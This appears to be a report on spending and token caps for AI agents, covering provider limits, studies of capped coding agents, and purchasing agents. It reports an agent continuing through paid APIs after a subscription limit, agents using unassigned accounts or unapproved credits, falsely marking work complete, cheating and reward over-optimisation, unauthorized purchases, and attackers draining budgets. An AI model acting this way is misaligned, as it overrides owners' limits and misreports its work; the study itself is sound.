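OpenAI's *Spend limits* states that an alert does not enforce a cap, which has not always been clear to customers. In May 2024, Willison welcomed a new monthly cap on OpenAI projects because the settings page said OpenAI would reject requests above it. Later, a customer wrote in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that support staff had confirmed that these limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. Anyone who had set a cap under the old rule and not tested it since would have had a soft budget without knowing it.

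Even the limits that stop requests can let some spending through. For workspaces that draw on shared credits, OpenAI warns that requests already in progress may leave a small negative balance. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for the separate caps on Gemini projects and makes customers responsible for what they spend in that time.

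A ten-minute delay matters more when an agent spends quickly. Ye and Tan cite a team whose agents spent $47,000 over eleven days because two of them kept asking each other for clarification. That is about $3 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have cost $30. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour would have spent more than $8,000 in the same ten minutes.

Overruns can also be larger than a customer expects. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, David (2026) complained that a project with a monthly limit of €600 had reached €1,006.55, including a jump of about €409 over two days. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't establish why the limit failed.

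Google's caps don't cover fixed commitments, such as reserved model capacity, which Google continues to bill after a cap has stopped a service, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. The caps also reset at the start of each month, when Google Cloud unblocks the service. If nobody has fixed the fault by then, a program that is still retrying can start spending the next month's budget.

### When a cap is hard

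For model calls, Khan sets out conditions under which reservation guarantees the limit. If cᵢ is the actual cost of call i, rᵢ is the amount reserved for it and B is the budget, then

c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ B

The right-hand inequality is simple arithmetic, as long as every call goes through the same ledger and no two calls can reserve the same money. The left-hand one depends on the provider. It holds only if the software never underestimates the size of the prompt, the model's answer stays within its maximum length, and prices don't rise without the software accounting for it. In 160 live runs at four randomness settings, no run exceeded the cap.

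Refunds also make the cap depend on the provider's usage reports, because the software uses them to decide how much of each reservation to free. Those reports can be incomplete, for example when a user cancels an answer halfway through. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported a fifth, every session did, by an average of 138% of the cap. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to about 23%, but 593 sessions still went over. A principal who doesn't trust the reports can give up refunds and count every reservation as spent. The cap then holds even if the reports are false, but if reservations are six times the actual cost, only about a sixth of the budget would be spent on calls.

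So if these conditions hold, a principal can put a hard cap on one metered resource. To do the same for another resource, the principal needs a separate upper bound on how much of it each action can use, and a separate ledger.

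## What happens to the work when the budget runs short?

A cap that prevents every overrun can still leave the principal with a half-written report or a program that doesn't run. How much work is lost depends on how tight the cap is and how well the agent uses its budget.

### A cap, an announcement and a placebo

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), Nabi, Alam and colleagues tested how a token cap affects a coding agent and whether telling the agent about the cap helps. They did 5,835 runs with two open models. In each run, the agent received a short program with a bug and submitted a corrected version. It then learned how many hidden tests that version had passed, and could try again.

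The main comparison used the larger model on 136 tasks, with four runs per task in each of five conditions. The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts.

| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
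| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The silent cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. All 253 runs that failed under the cap ended because another attempt might have exceeded it.

Telling agents their budget raised the success rate under the cap from 53.5% to 57.9%, but a group given an irrelevant sentence instead reached 60.7%. Nabi and colleagues included this placebo because any extra sentence in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour. The placebo was about as long as the budget statement and mentioned only that the task belonged to a batch of automated repair evaluations. The budget statement did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better, so the improvement can't be attributed to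 the budget information itself.

Other ways of telling the agent about its budget did no better. A countdown after every turn gave a success rate of 58.0%, against 58.7% for a neutral placebo message. Under a tighter cap, with room for about one attempt, the success rate was 4.2 points lower with the announcement than with the placebo. The placebo may have helped because it mentioned an evaluation, but Nabi and colleagues tried only one wording, so the reason is unclear.

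### What the lost repairs would have cost

The average twelvefold saving makes the cap look more worthwhile than it was. Without the cap, each run used about 9,460 more tokens and was 20 percentage points more likely to succeed. Each additional repair therefore took about 47,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output in the earlier example, that is about 70 cents, which many principals would pay for a working program.

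Most of the saving came from runs that were making no progress. The uncapped agents had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and 136 of their 544 runs reached it. If those runs each used close to 40,000 tokens, they account for well over 90% of all the tokens used without a cap. A somewhat higher cap could probably have kept most of the saving while preventing fewer repairs. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate rose from 63.0% when the cap allowed one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. The four-attempt cap was still less than a tenth of the safety ceiling.

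These figures come from tests in which two models, both far weaker than the best available in 2026, made small repairs to single functions. The larger model had 30 billion parameters. The smaller had 4 billion, and solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none under any cap. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a frontier model on problems from real software projects, but couldn't afford the cloud computing. A more capable agent might benefit more from being told its budget, particularly if the budget is measured in something easy to track, such as turns.

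### Agents expect to need less than they do

To plan around a limit, an agent has to know roughly how much more it will need. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can estimate this by letting them finish tasks without a limit and recording every turn. They replayed each recording up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would use. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. If it predicted 400 to 700 more tokens and the recorded run used 900 more, the estimate was too optimistic.

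The test covered five models and four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, software repairs and the simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates were more often too low than too high. Skill at a task did little to improve the estimates. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

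The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became sharply more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model declared its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it wrongly declared success impossible in 6.6% of its estimates during successful runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have saved 56%, with an error rate of 2.8%.

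Suppose a firm runs 100 tasks at $1 each and 40 fail. Halving the cost of the failures saves $20, and a three-point drop in the success rate loses three finished tasks. The firm saves about $7 for each task it loses, so the rule is worthwhile only if a finished task is worth less than that. The real saving would be smaller, because the firm would also pay for the estimate at every turn.

Early stopping can still waste less work than a tight cap, because it is meant to end hopeless runs and let slow ones continue, whereas a cap ends both when they reach the limit.

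### Dividing one budget among several problems

An agent may also have a large enough budget but spend it on the wrong things. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once, from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single shared budget. That budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set.

Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to work out, in hindsight, the best way to divide the shared budget. That division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With 20% of its usual tokens and no tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 of six mathematics problems. It would have solved 3.94 with the best division.

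No agent could have known that division in advance, so the gap overstates what better planning could achieve. An equal split needs no such knowledge, and it still beat at least three of the six models when they had 80% of their usual tokens and no tools. (This comparison is generous too, since it counts a problem as solved if any recorded success fits within a sixth of the budget.)

Part of the trouble is that models spend their budget on problems in the order they arrive. Although the order was random, every model working without tools was less accurate on the last problem than on the first. With the tighter budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, compared with an equal share of 17%.

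A larger budget changed how agents with tools failed. With 20% of their usual budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used it up on other problems. With 80%, the most common cause for four of the six models was stopping after partial progress on problems they had solved when given each one separately. Raising a cap therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the extra budget to finish.

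Wang and colleagues improved agents' scores in some cases by requiring them to briefly attempt every problem before returning to any. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and the two other models tested also improved at programming, where running the code shows whether an attempt is promising. In abstract reasoning, the same rule lowered the score of Tencent's Hy-3 from 1.22 to 0.48.

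### What training on budgets changes

Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to train an agent to divide its budget, but Lamb and colleagues show that training can teach some of this skill. Agents penalized during their training for exceeding the budget generally used more steps and tokens when the task was harder or the stated budget was larger. Agents trained only to complete tasks also used more on harder ones, but the budget had little effect on how much they used. Even for the penalized agents, the number of app calls depended mainly on difficulty.

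Training involves a trade-off between finishing more work and obeying the limit more often. One version scored any over-budget attempt −1, even if it completed the task. Agents trained this way generally kept to their budgets best, but their average rate of success within budget was 6.0 points below that of the best method. That shortfall was nearly twice that of agents that earned nothing for an over-budget success. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit. A firm with a separate hard cap may prefer the milder penalty, since the cap already stops overspending.

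Some of this skill can be specific to the task. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether it would finish the box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting how much budget it would need was harder, and after further training its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Trained models kept 17% to 36% of their score when moved to a different kind of task.

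### Runs that end with nothing to hand over

In the worst case, the principal pays for the whole budget and gets nothing usable. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process, such as product listings, and a budget of five million tokens. The budget was far too small to put every item through a large language model, so the agents had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. They could check their remaining budget at any time and were warned in their instructions that the run would end at the limit.

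The token cap stopped 21 of 60 runs, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at an average cost of about $12 a run. In one run, Sol mentioned keeping an eye on the budget in its reasoning summary, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another and soon used up the budget.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, and some improved greatly. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But with these reruns included, 47 of the 60 runs still fell short of what the same model could do by answering item by item, down from 48. The cut-off caused some of the bad results, but most were caused by poor decisions.

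A principal can reduce this kind of loss by having the agent save a usable draft early and improve it as it goes. Nabi and colleagues note that the coding agent SWE-agent does something similar by automatically submitting its existing edits when a run goes over budget.

### Do agents cut corners when resources run low?

An agent short of budget might also skip checks, break rules or report unfinished work as complete. The evidence for this is limited, and most of it doesn't separate the effects of scarcity from those of other factors.

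*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which the rules conflicted with the goal. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, but no train would arrive in time. Under high pressure, GPT-4o passed 55% of rule checks, down from 71%, and reached the goal 69% of the time, up from 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 47% of rule checks, down from 69%, and also reached the goal less often. But the pressure combined scarce resources with urgent requests, failing tools and conflicting rules, so the experiment can't show what a small budget does by itself. The models are also at least a year old. *PropensityBench* (2025) treats resource deprivation as one of six separate kinds of pressure, so its design is better suited to isolating the effect of scarce resources.

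More direct evidence comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Its researchers saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of room for text, according to Fortune (2025). The model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and often had plenty left. Cognition solved the problem by enabling a limit of a million tokens but letting the model use only 200,000. In this one company's experience with one model, the shortcuts seem to have depended on the model's estimate of its remaining tokens, so a principal who announces a tight budget could conceivably cause them too.

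Evidence from models' internal activity is mixed. Anthropic found that artificially stimulating activity patterns related to desperation made Claude more likely to cheat on a programming task it could not solve. According to The Transmitter, the same patterns appeared when Claude noticed it had used much of its computing budget, but in that case it decided to be efficient and carried on with the remaining tasks.

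When agents can make only a few checks, they may also choose the wrong ones. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes measurements by Nakayashiki in which agents mostly checked the stored notes that supported their existing plan. They were much less likely to check a note that stated a constraint relevant to the decision. An agent like this could keep following a spending rule that its principal has since changed.

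None of these studies establishes that a low budget makes agents claim to have finished when they haven't. The clearest such claim came from an agent with about 4.95 million of its five million tokens left. In one of Sonthalia and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of more than two million items and saw only the first 49 lines. It ignored a notice that there were more, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete.

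### Actions left half done

An unfinished report wastes money and time but does little other harm. Stopping is more dangerous when the agent has already changed something in the outside world. Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent is switching to a cheaper paper supplier. It cancels the standing order with the old supplier but reaches its token limit before ordering from the new one. The workshop runs out of paper even though the agent has spent none of the $2,000.

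A higher cap makes this rarer but cannot rule it out, since the agent can reach any limit between two steps. The agent could instead place the new order before cancelling the old one. The system could also reserve budget for groups of actions, not just single calls, so that the agent starts a change only if it has enough budget to finish or undo it.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate reserve for interrupted work. The system holds back a fixed fraction ρ of the total cap of H tokens, which leaves (1 − ρ)H for ordinary steps. An interrupted step can draw on the reserve, but nothing refills it, so repeated failures can't keep a task running indefinitely.

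Before it resumes, the system checks the outside application to find out which actions took effect. It keeps those that succeeded and may retry those that definitely did not happen. Like Agent libOS, it doesn't repeat an action whose outcome it can't establish. In tests with deliberate interference, the system eventually completed 59% to 81% of the steps that entered recovery, depending on the type of interference. The method needs a reliable record to check, such as a supplier's order database, so it would be much less useful after a phone call.

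### Outsiders who use up the budget

Agents read web pages, documents and replies from other companies' services. Someone who controls that material can make an agent waste tokens on it, which increases the principal's bill. A cap limits the bill but moves part of the harm to the task. Once the attacker has used up the budget, the agent stops and the people who depend on it lose the service.

Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on simulated customer-service tasks, setting each step's allowance from records of normal work. Without an attack, the controls barely affected the results. Overall success was 76% with and without the controls for one model, and 86% against 83% for another. Under one type of attack, the controls cut token use by up to 77% and lowered success by at most six points. Under the strongest version of a different attack, the controls cut token use by only 22.5% and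 lowered success from 57% to 43%.

A separate limit for each task can keep an attack on one task from stopping the others. If the purchasing agent may use at most 100,000 of its five million monthly tokens on any one order, a hostile supplier's page can use up only 2% of the month's budget. Without that limit, the page could use up the whole budget and stop the rest of the month's orders. An attacker could still disrupt one order after another, so the firm also needs an alert when several tasks in a row reach their limits.

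### How much room to leave

Runaway costs are often far above normal ones, so even a generous cap can prevent most of the loss. Suppose the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 would normally have needed ten calls, at about $3 each. A cap of $300, ten times the normal cost, would have prevented more than 99% of the bill. Lowering the cap to $30 would have saved at most another $270 and would have stopped any reconciliation that needed an eleventh call.

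A tight cap makes more sense when a failed task does little harm and the agent can easily start again, as in a large batch of similar experiments. The harm from interrupting live orders or database changes has little to do with the price of the tokens, so adding a few dollars to the budget may be worthwhile. But a larger budget also gives a faulty or misled agent more steps in which to do damage that its spending doesn't measure.

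## Do agents get round a budget?

An agent can use up its budget without getting round it. Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent may spend $2,000 a month by card, and the owner must approve any order above $500. If the agent spends $1,990 on things the workshop needs, it has used its allowance as intended. If it buys an $800 workbench as two $400 orders, each order satisfies the $500 rule, but the rule's purpose is defeated because the owner never gets to consider the purchase. If it reaches $2,000 and then buys from a supplier that sends an invoice later, it keeps spending through a channel that the card limit doesn't cover. The split order and the invoiced purchase are both gaming in the sense used here, whatever led the agent to make them.

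Agents commonly exhaust their budgets without trying to get round them, often through waste. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines exhaustion as use beyond reasonable bounds, such as endless loops or repeating the same failing command. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. None of the eight mechanisms in Khan's catalogue of overruns involves an agent finding another source of money. A principal can't tell from the meter alone whether an agent is gaming the budget, because honest work or a fault can reach the limit, and an agent can stay below it while spending elsewhere.

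### The Codex bill of July 2026

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes a limited amount of use. The developer told each session to keep working until its share was complete and not to use the ChatGPT website, but didn't mention services that charge by use, because the developer didn't plan to use any.

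One session reached its subscription limit, but the work continued through programs the agent had written. These programs called OpenAI's API, using credentials from the developer's own application, and Google's Gemini. Both services were billed separately from the subscription.

The billing records show 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, at a cost of about $453. The developer had set a monthly limit of $600 for the organisation, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill came to $812.47. The Gemini charges are extra, and the developer can't say how large they were because the application used the same credentials.

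The subscription limit did stop the session itself, which displayed a message offering the choice to wait or pay for more, and nobody chose to pay. The programs' calls never triggered that message and didn't appear in Codex's request log, so the developer found them on the billing page.

The $600 limit was a separate safeguard, and the developer reports that it behaved like a notification. Requests already in progress can also carry a bill past a hard limit, so we can't tell the cause from the overrun alone. If the limit had stopped spending at $600, the month's bill would have been about $212 lower, a saving of less than half the cost of the incident. It might also have cut off the developer's application.

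The reason for the agent's switch is less clear, though it wouldn't have changed the bill. The developer says the agent wrote the programs after the session hit its limit. But the line numbers in the post place the programs at the start of the saved transcript and the limit message at the end. The transcript seems to begin partway through a program, so an earlier limit message could be missing. If none is, the agent was already using the paid service while it still had some of its allowance, and the limit didn't prompt the switch.

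One commenter in the thread called the incident more a governance gap than a failure of the model, because the set-up did not separate access to credentials from permission to spend. The developer agreed. Another commenter pointed out that users often want a coding agent to try a second route when the first is blocked, for example when it connects to GitHub. The developer answered that those alternatives cost nothing.

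The permissions made the charges possible but don't fully explain them. The developer said Anthropic's Claude Code had always either asked before spending money or found a free alternative. An agent that did the same would have avoided the bill, even with access to the same credentials. OpenAI staff replied that the company was investigating and closed the thread without giving a cause.

### What happens when the approved route is blocked

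The Codex case is one user's report of one session. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides controlled evidence from ten models on seven simulated workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a budget shortfall threatens to slow down a cloud service. The agent can scale the service down or request more money, but it can also take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline and can use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it.

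Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. The 5.1% figure does not measure the rate of budget evasion, because some tasks concerned other things, such as shutdown controls, and two of the eight versions of each task permitted the shortcut.

The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task. Each version had 210 runs, so at least 33 of the 86 cases came from the version with the blocked route. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent that reaches a hard budget is in a similar situation, because the approved way of finishing the task no longer works.

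Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify what the agent did and make no claim about why. Ordinary persistence could explain it. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in locked-down environments and recorded an average of 10.5 refused attempts in runs that met a network block. An agent that keeps trying will eventually find a way round the block if one exists.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges agents without regard to motive. Using a colleague's credentials without permission counts as a violation even if the agent admits it afterwards or the colleague would obviously have agreed. In one test, a user with a deadline asked an agent to submit a code change, then went into a meeting. The agent lacked the access to complete the last step, so it reported the problem and left two commands for the user to run.

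Clear instructions can make this more likely. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents take reasonable-looking steps that the user never authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, reports that Claude Code did so in 0.0% of runs when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they didn't. The survey suggests that the agent may be responding to that statement instead of working out the limits from the task. If so, a list of prohibitions might protect only against what it names, and the Codex instructions named a website but not paid services.

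### Twenty purchases under a $50 limit

A limit on each transaction does not limit the total. An agent that may spend up to $50 at a time, with no other restriction, can make twenty purchases of $45 and spend $900. A total limit of $200 would allow four of those purchases and block the fifth. But if a total limit resets each month, an agent with $2,000 a month can spend $4,000 in two days by using one month's budget on its last day and the next month's on its first.

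A limit on total spending also can't replace an approval rule. The $800 workbench fits within the monthly $2,000 limit whether or not the owner sees the order. To catch the split, a system would have to recognise that the two $400 orders belong together, perhaps because they go to the same supplier in the same week. This check would also flag some innocent repeat orders.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of payments between AI agents over blockchains, describes how payments that each satisfy the rules can together exceed what the principal intended. This can happen through repetition, splitting or timing, or when several agents divide the payments among themselves. The review recommends controls that take past behaviour into account. Its argument is based on how the checks work, and it doesn't measure how often agents do these things.

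There is much more evidence about people than about AI agents. US federal rules forbid employees with government payment cards to split a purchase to stay under a limit, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *Short Take*. In a Maryland county, auditors found 123 possible split purchases in one year and examined 13. All 13 had been split to avoid a $5,000 limit, according to the *January 2025 Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025). The auditors examined suspicious cases, so this doesn't show how common splitting was.

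*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) studies public purchasing across Colombia. Agencies there can use a quick procedure for purchases up to a threshold, which depends on the agency's budget and changes each January with the minimum wage. From 2015 to 2026, agencies made 49,631 more purchases just below the threshold than expected from a smooth distribution. These extra purchases made up 86% of all purchases in the 5% range below the threshold. The cluster moved with the threshold every year, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it.

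Splitting purchases explains little of the cluster just below the threshold. Purchases there were no more likely than other small purchases to have a similar one from the same agency within 45 days. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2.0%. Buyers apparently also lowered their estimates or moved purchases from other procedures into the quick one.

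Agencies must hold an open tender for contracts above a higher threshold. Contracts that buyers had kept just below it attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for those just above. The law allows agencies to increase a contract's value by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the contracts kept below the threshold ended up above it. If the system checks only new orders, the workshop's agent could do the same by placing a $450 order and later amending it to $600.

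Buyers also moved some of their contracting to earlier dates or another procedure. Colombia bans most contracting without competition in the four months before a presidential election. Compliance was almost complete, with such contracts falling by 95% during the ban. But they roughly tripled in the two weeks before it began, and small purchases rose by 18% while it lasted.

These studies show what to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI agents get round a budget. Officials may want to save time or favour a supplier, and an agent doesn't have those motives unless its training or instructions give it similar ones. However, an agent can place twenty orders in the time an official needs for one.

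### Lowering the recorded harm but not the real harm

Training can also lead an agent to behave in ways that make the meter read too low. The evidence is mostly experimental and begins with work on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained a second to imitate it. Optimising too hard for the second model's score made the results worse as scored by the first.

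In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with constraints. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue conversations and scored each reply on how similar it was to a reference reply and whether it had the same intent. As either score rose, overall quality improved and then declined. They used adjustable Lagrange multipliers to bring each score up to its turning point and hold it there, which gave better results than ordinary training.

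Thresholds 10% too high or too low did worse. A designer therefore has to know roughly where the turning point is, and finding it requires a measure of true quality, at least occasionally. In this experiment, that measure was itself an average of automatic scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model built on a language model and again needed a more trusted model to find the turning point.

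Safe RLHF limits harm with a second learned model, the cost model, which scores responses for harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists separating reward from cost as one way to restrain over-optimisation. But the cost model is also an imperfect measure. Suppose two harmful responses both have a true cost of 4, and the cost model scores one at 4 and the other, which sounds more cautious, at −1. A penalty on recorded cost moves training towards the second response, which lowers the recorded cost by 5 without reducing the harm.

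Random error can have a similar effect. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average. But if the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With more actions to choose from, the average falls further.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found this bias in simulated robots. With both constrained policy optimization and the PID Lagrangian method, the agents' predicted costs were consistently lower than the true average over 1,000 episodes, which made dangerous situations look safe. They greatly reduced violations by adding a cost to situations that resembled earlier unsafe ones.

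In those simulations, the environment still recorded every actual cost correctly, so a cut-off based on that record would have worked. A chatbot trained with a cost model has no such record, only the cost model's scores.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested what happens when a system searches for high rewards among responses that a learned safety filter has passed. They generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, removed those the filter rejected and selected the one with the highest reward. A separate classifier then judged whether it was safe. Of the selected responses that passed the filter, 9.1% were unsafe when there was one response to choose from and 13.4% when there were 256.

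Rare errors can matter this much because a larger search is more likely to find them. If 1% of responses are unsafe but pass the filter and score higher than any safe response, a search through 100 responses will select one of them about 63% of the time, and a search through 500 about 99% of the time.

The result also depended on the reward model. With a different one, and the same filter and responses, the share of unsafe selections fell to 6.8%. No model was trained in this experiment, so intent can't explain the increase, which came from selection alone. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in training, where the model changes in response to the scores.

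Experiments that use the same cost model for training and testing can't show whether an agent has got round its budget. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, plot the harmfulness of their finished models as scored by their own cost model. To find out whether harm has fallen, a developer needs to have the same responses scored by both the cost model and a judge that wasn't used in training.

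## Can an agent act against its user's wishes and stay within budget?

An agent can spend badly just by making a poor choice below its limit, without splitting an order or finding a second source of money. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested how far sixteen language models would go with a purchase when nobody was there to approve it.

When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the user's stated ceiling, the agents went ahead with the purchase in about 0.4% of cases. When the price was below the ceiling and the instructions left the decision largely to them, they went ahead in 91% to 99% of cases, with little difference between items priced at 12% of the ceiling and items priced at 90%. They also went ahead in 89% of cases when told that the item was a poor match for the user's taste.

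The ceiling was written in the agent's prompt, and no payment system enforced it. The agents obeyed it anyway, so a hard limit would have changed almost nothing in this test. Obeying was easy because each agent saw the price next to the limit and had only one purchase to consider. Keeping within a budget over a long task is harder, as Lamb and colleagues found. Shimizu and colleagues also added the over-ceiling test after their main experiment. Even so, the agents behaved as if any price under the ceiling were acceptable.

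An agent overreaches when it commits its principal further than the principal would have allowed without being consulted. The card issuer can't detect this because it records only the price.

### Changing one thing at a time

The clothing scenarios were based on real Amazon reviewers who had raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about at least two purchases. The hotel scenarios drew on concerns in Booking.com reviews. In the base case, every factor favoured buying. The item suited the user's taste, the product information resolved the user's concern, the price was normal, and the item was in stock and returnable. The researchers then changed one of these factors and kept the product and request the same, so they could attribute any change in the agent's decision to that factor.

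The agent could recommend the item, shortlist it, add it to the cart, go to checkout or buy it. It could also look for more information, ask the user or stop. Shimizu and colleagues counted adding to the cart, going to checkout and buying as commitments, and 97% of commitments reached checkout or purchase. They repeated the test under five standing instructions. The strictest required the agent to ask the user when it had any doubt, and the loosest was to "just buy the best match" without checking.

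| Problem with the purchase | Commitments, strictest instruction | Commitments, loosest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None (clothing) | 34% | 97% |
| Clothing information missing or contradictory | 0% | 40% |
| Clothing not returnable | 8% | 83% |
| Hotel booking not refundable | 19% | 90% |

The models differed most when product information was weak. Under the loosest instruction, Google's Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time, while some smaller models almost never did.

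The figures for final sales are more worrying for anyone who relies on a price limit. In the scenarios, a returnable item could be sent back within 30 days for about $8 in shipping, so a mistaken $90 purchase would cost the user about $8 if the item was returnable and up to $90 if it wasn't. That difference matters far more than the one between a $60 item and a $90 item, but a price limit doesn't account for it, and most of the agents ignored it once they could act freely.

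A price limit also can't catch a fake bargain, because a low price is what makes it attractive. Shimizu and colleagues offered models the same item at 12% of the limit, either as an end-of-season clearance from the regular seller or as an unexplained discount from a new seller with no ratings. The more careful models refused the second offer under every instruction, but others accepted it as the instructions loosened.

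Low stock also made the agents less careful, while people who judged the same scenarios became more cautious. When information was missing and the item was about to sell out, the agents' commitments under the loosest instruction rose by 12 percentage points on average, and by as much as 40 for one model.

Each agent also had to report whether the product information was adequate. In 60% of the commitments made on weak information, the agent had marked that information as missing or conflicting, so many of these purchases did not come from misreading the product page. When a product was a poor match for the user's taste, the agents usually rated the information as adequate, and the mismatch did little to stop them. Even the Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models committed to 57% to 77% of the poor matches.

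### What people would have allowed

To find out how far an agent should go, Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to imagine they were the shopper. For each case they judged, participants marked the furthest step they would allow without being asked: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. They gave 1,110 answers across 270 cases.

Even in the base case, only 26 of 63 answers allowed an automatic purchase, while 33 called for confirmation and four ruled the purchase out. For poor taste matches, 29% of answers allowed one. This caution fits a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite. In that survey, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

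The researchers then looked at the cases where a rater had not allowed an automatic purchase and counted how often each model bought anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 39%. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest, 87%.

These rates measure purchases made without permission, which are not always bad purchases. If a rater chose "confirm first" for a good pair of shoes, an agent that bought them without asking would count as overreaching, although the rater might well have said yes. The prompt also pushed the agents towards buying by stating that the user wanted the purchase completed, did not want to be contacted unless truly necessary, and would regard a recommendation as an unfinished task. A person who gives such an instruction may want fewer questions than the raters did.

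The raters also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. Agreement was highest on final sales and lowest on suspicious prices and poor taste matches, so the 89% figure for poor matches doesn't mean that 89% were clear mistakes. The raters were playing a role and weren't spending their own money. Two of them had co-written the paper and supplied 30% of the answers, although removing those answers left the main results unchanged. Each agent decided in a single exchange, whereas a real shopping agent could first search for the missing information.

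### A check before the purchase

A spending limit asks whether the agent can afford an item. Shimizu and colleagues tested a second check, which asks whether the product information resolves the user's main concern. It works in three steps:

1. The agent proposes a purchase.
2. A separate, cheaper model reads the user's concern and the product information, and judges whether the information is sufficient.
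3. If it is, the purchase goes ahead. If it isn't, the system asks the user to confirm.

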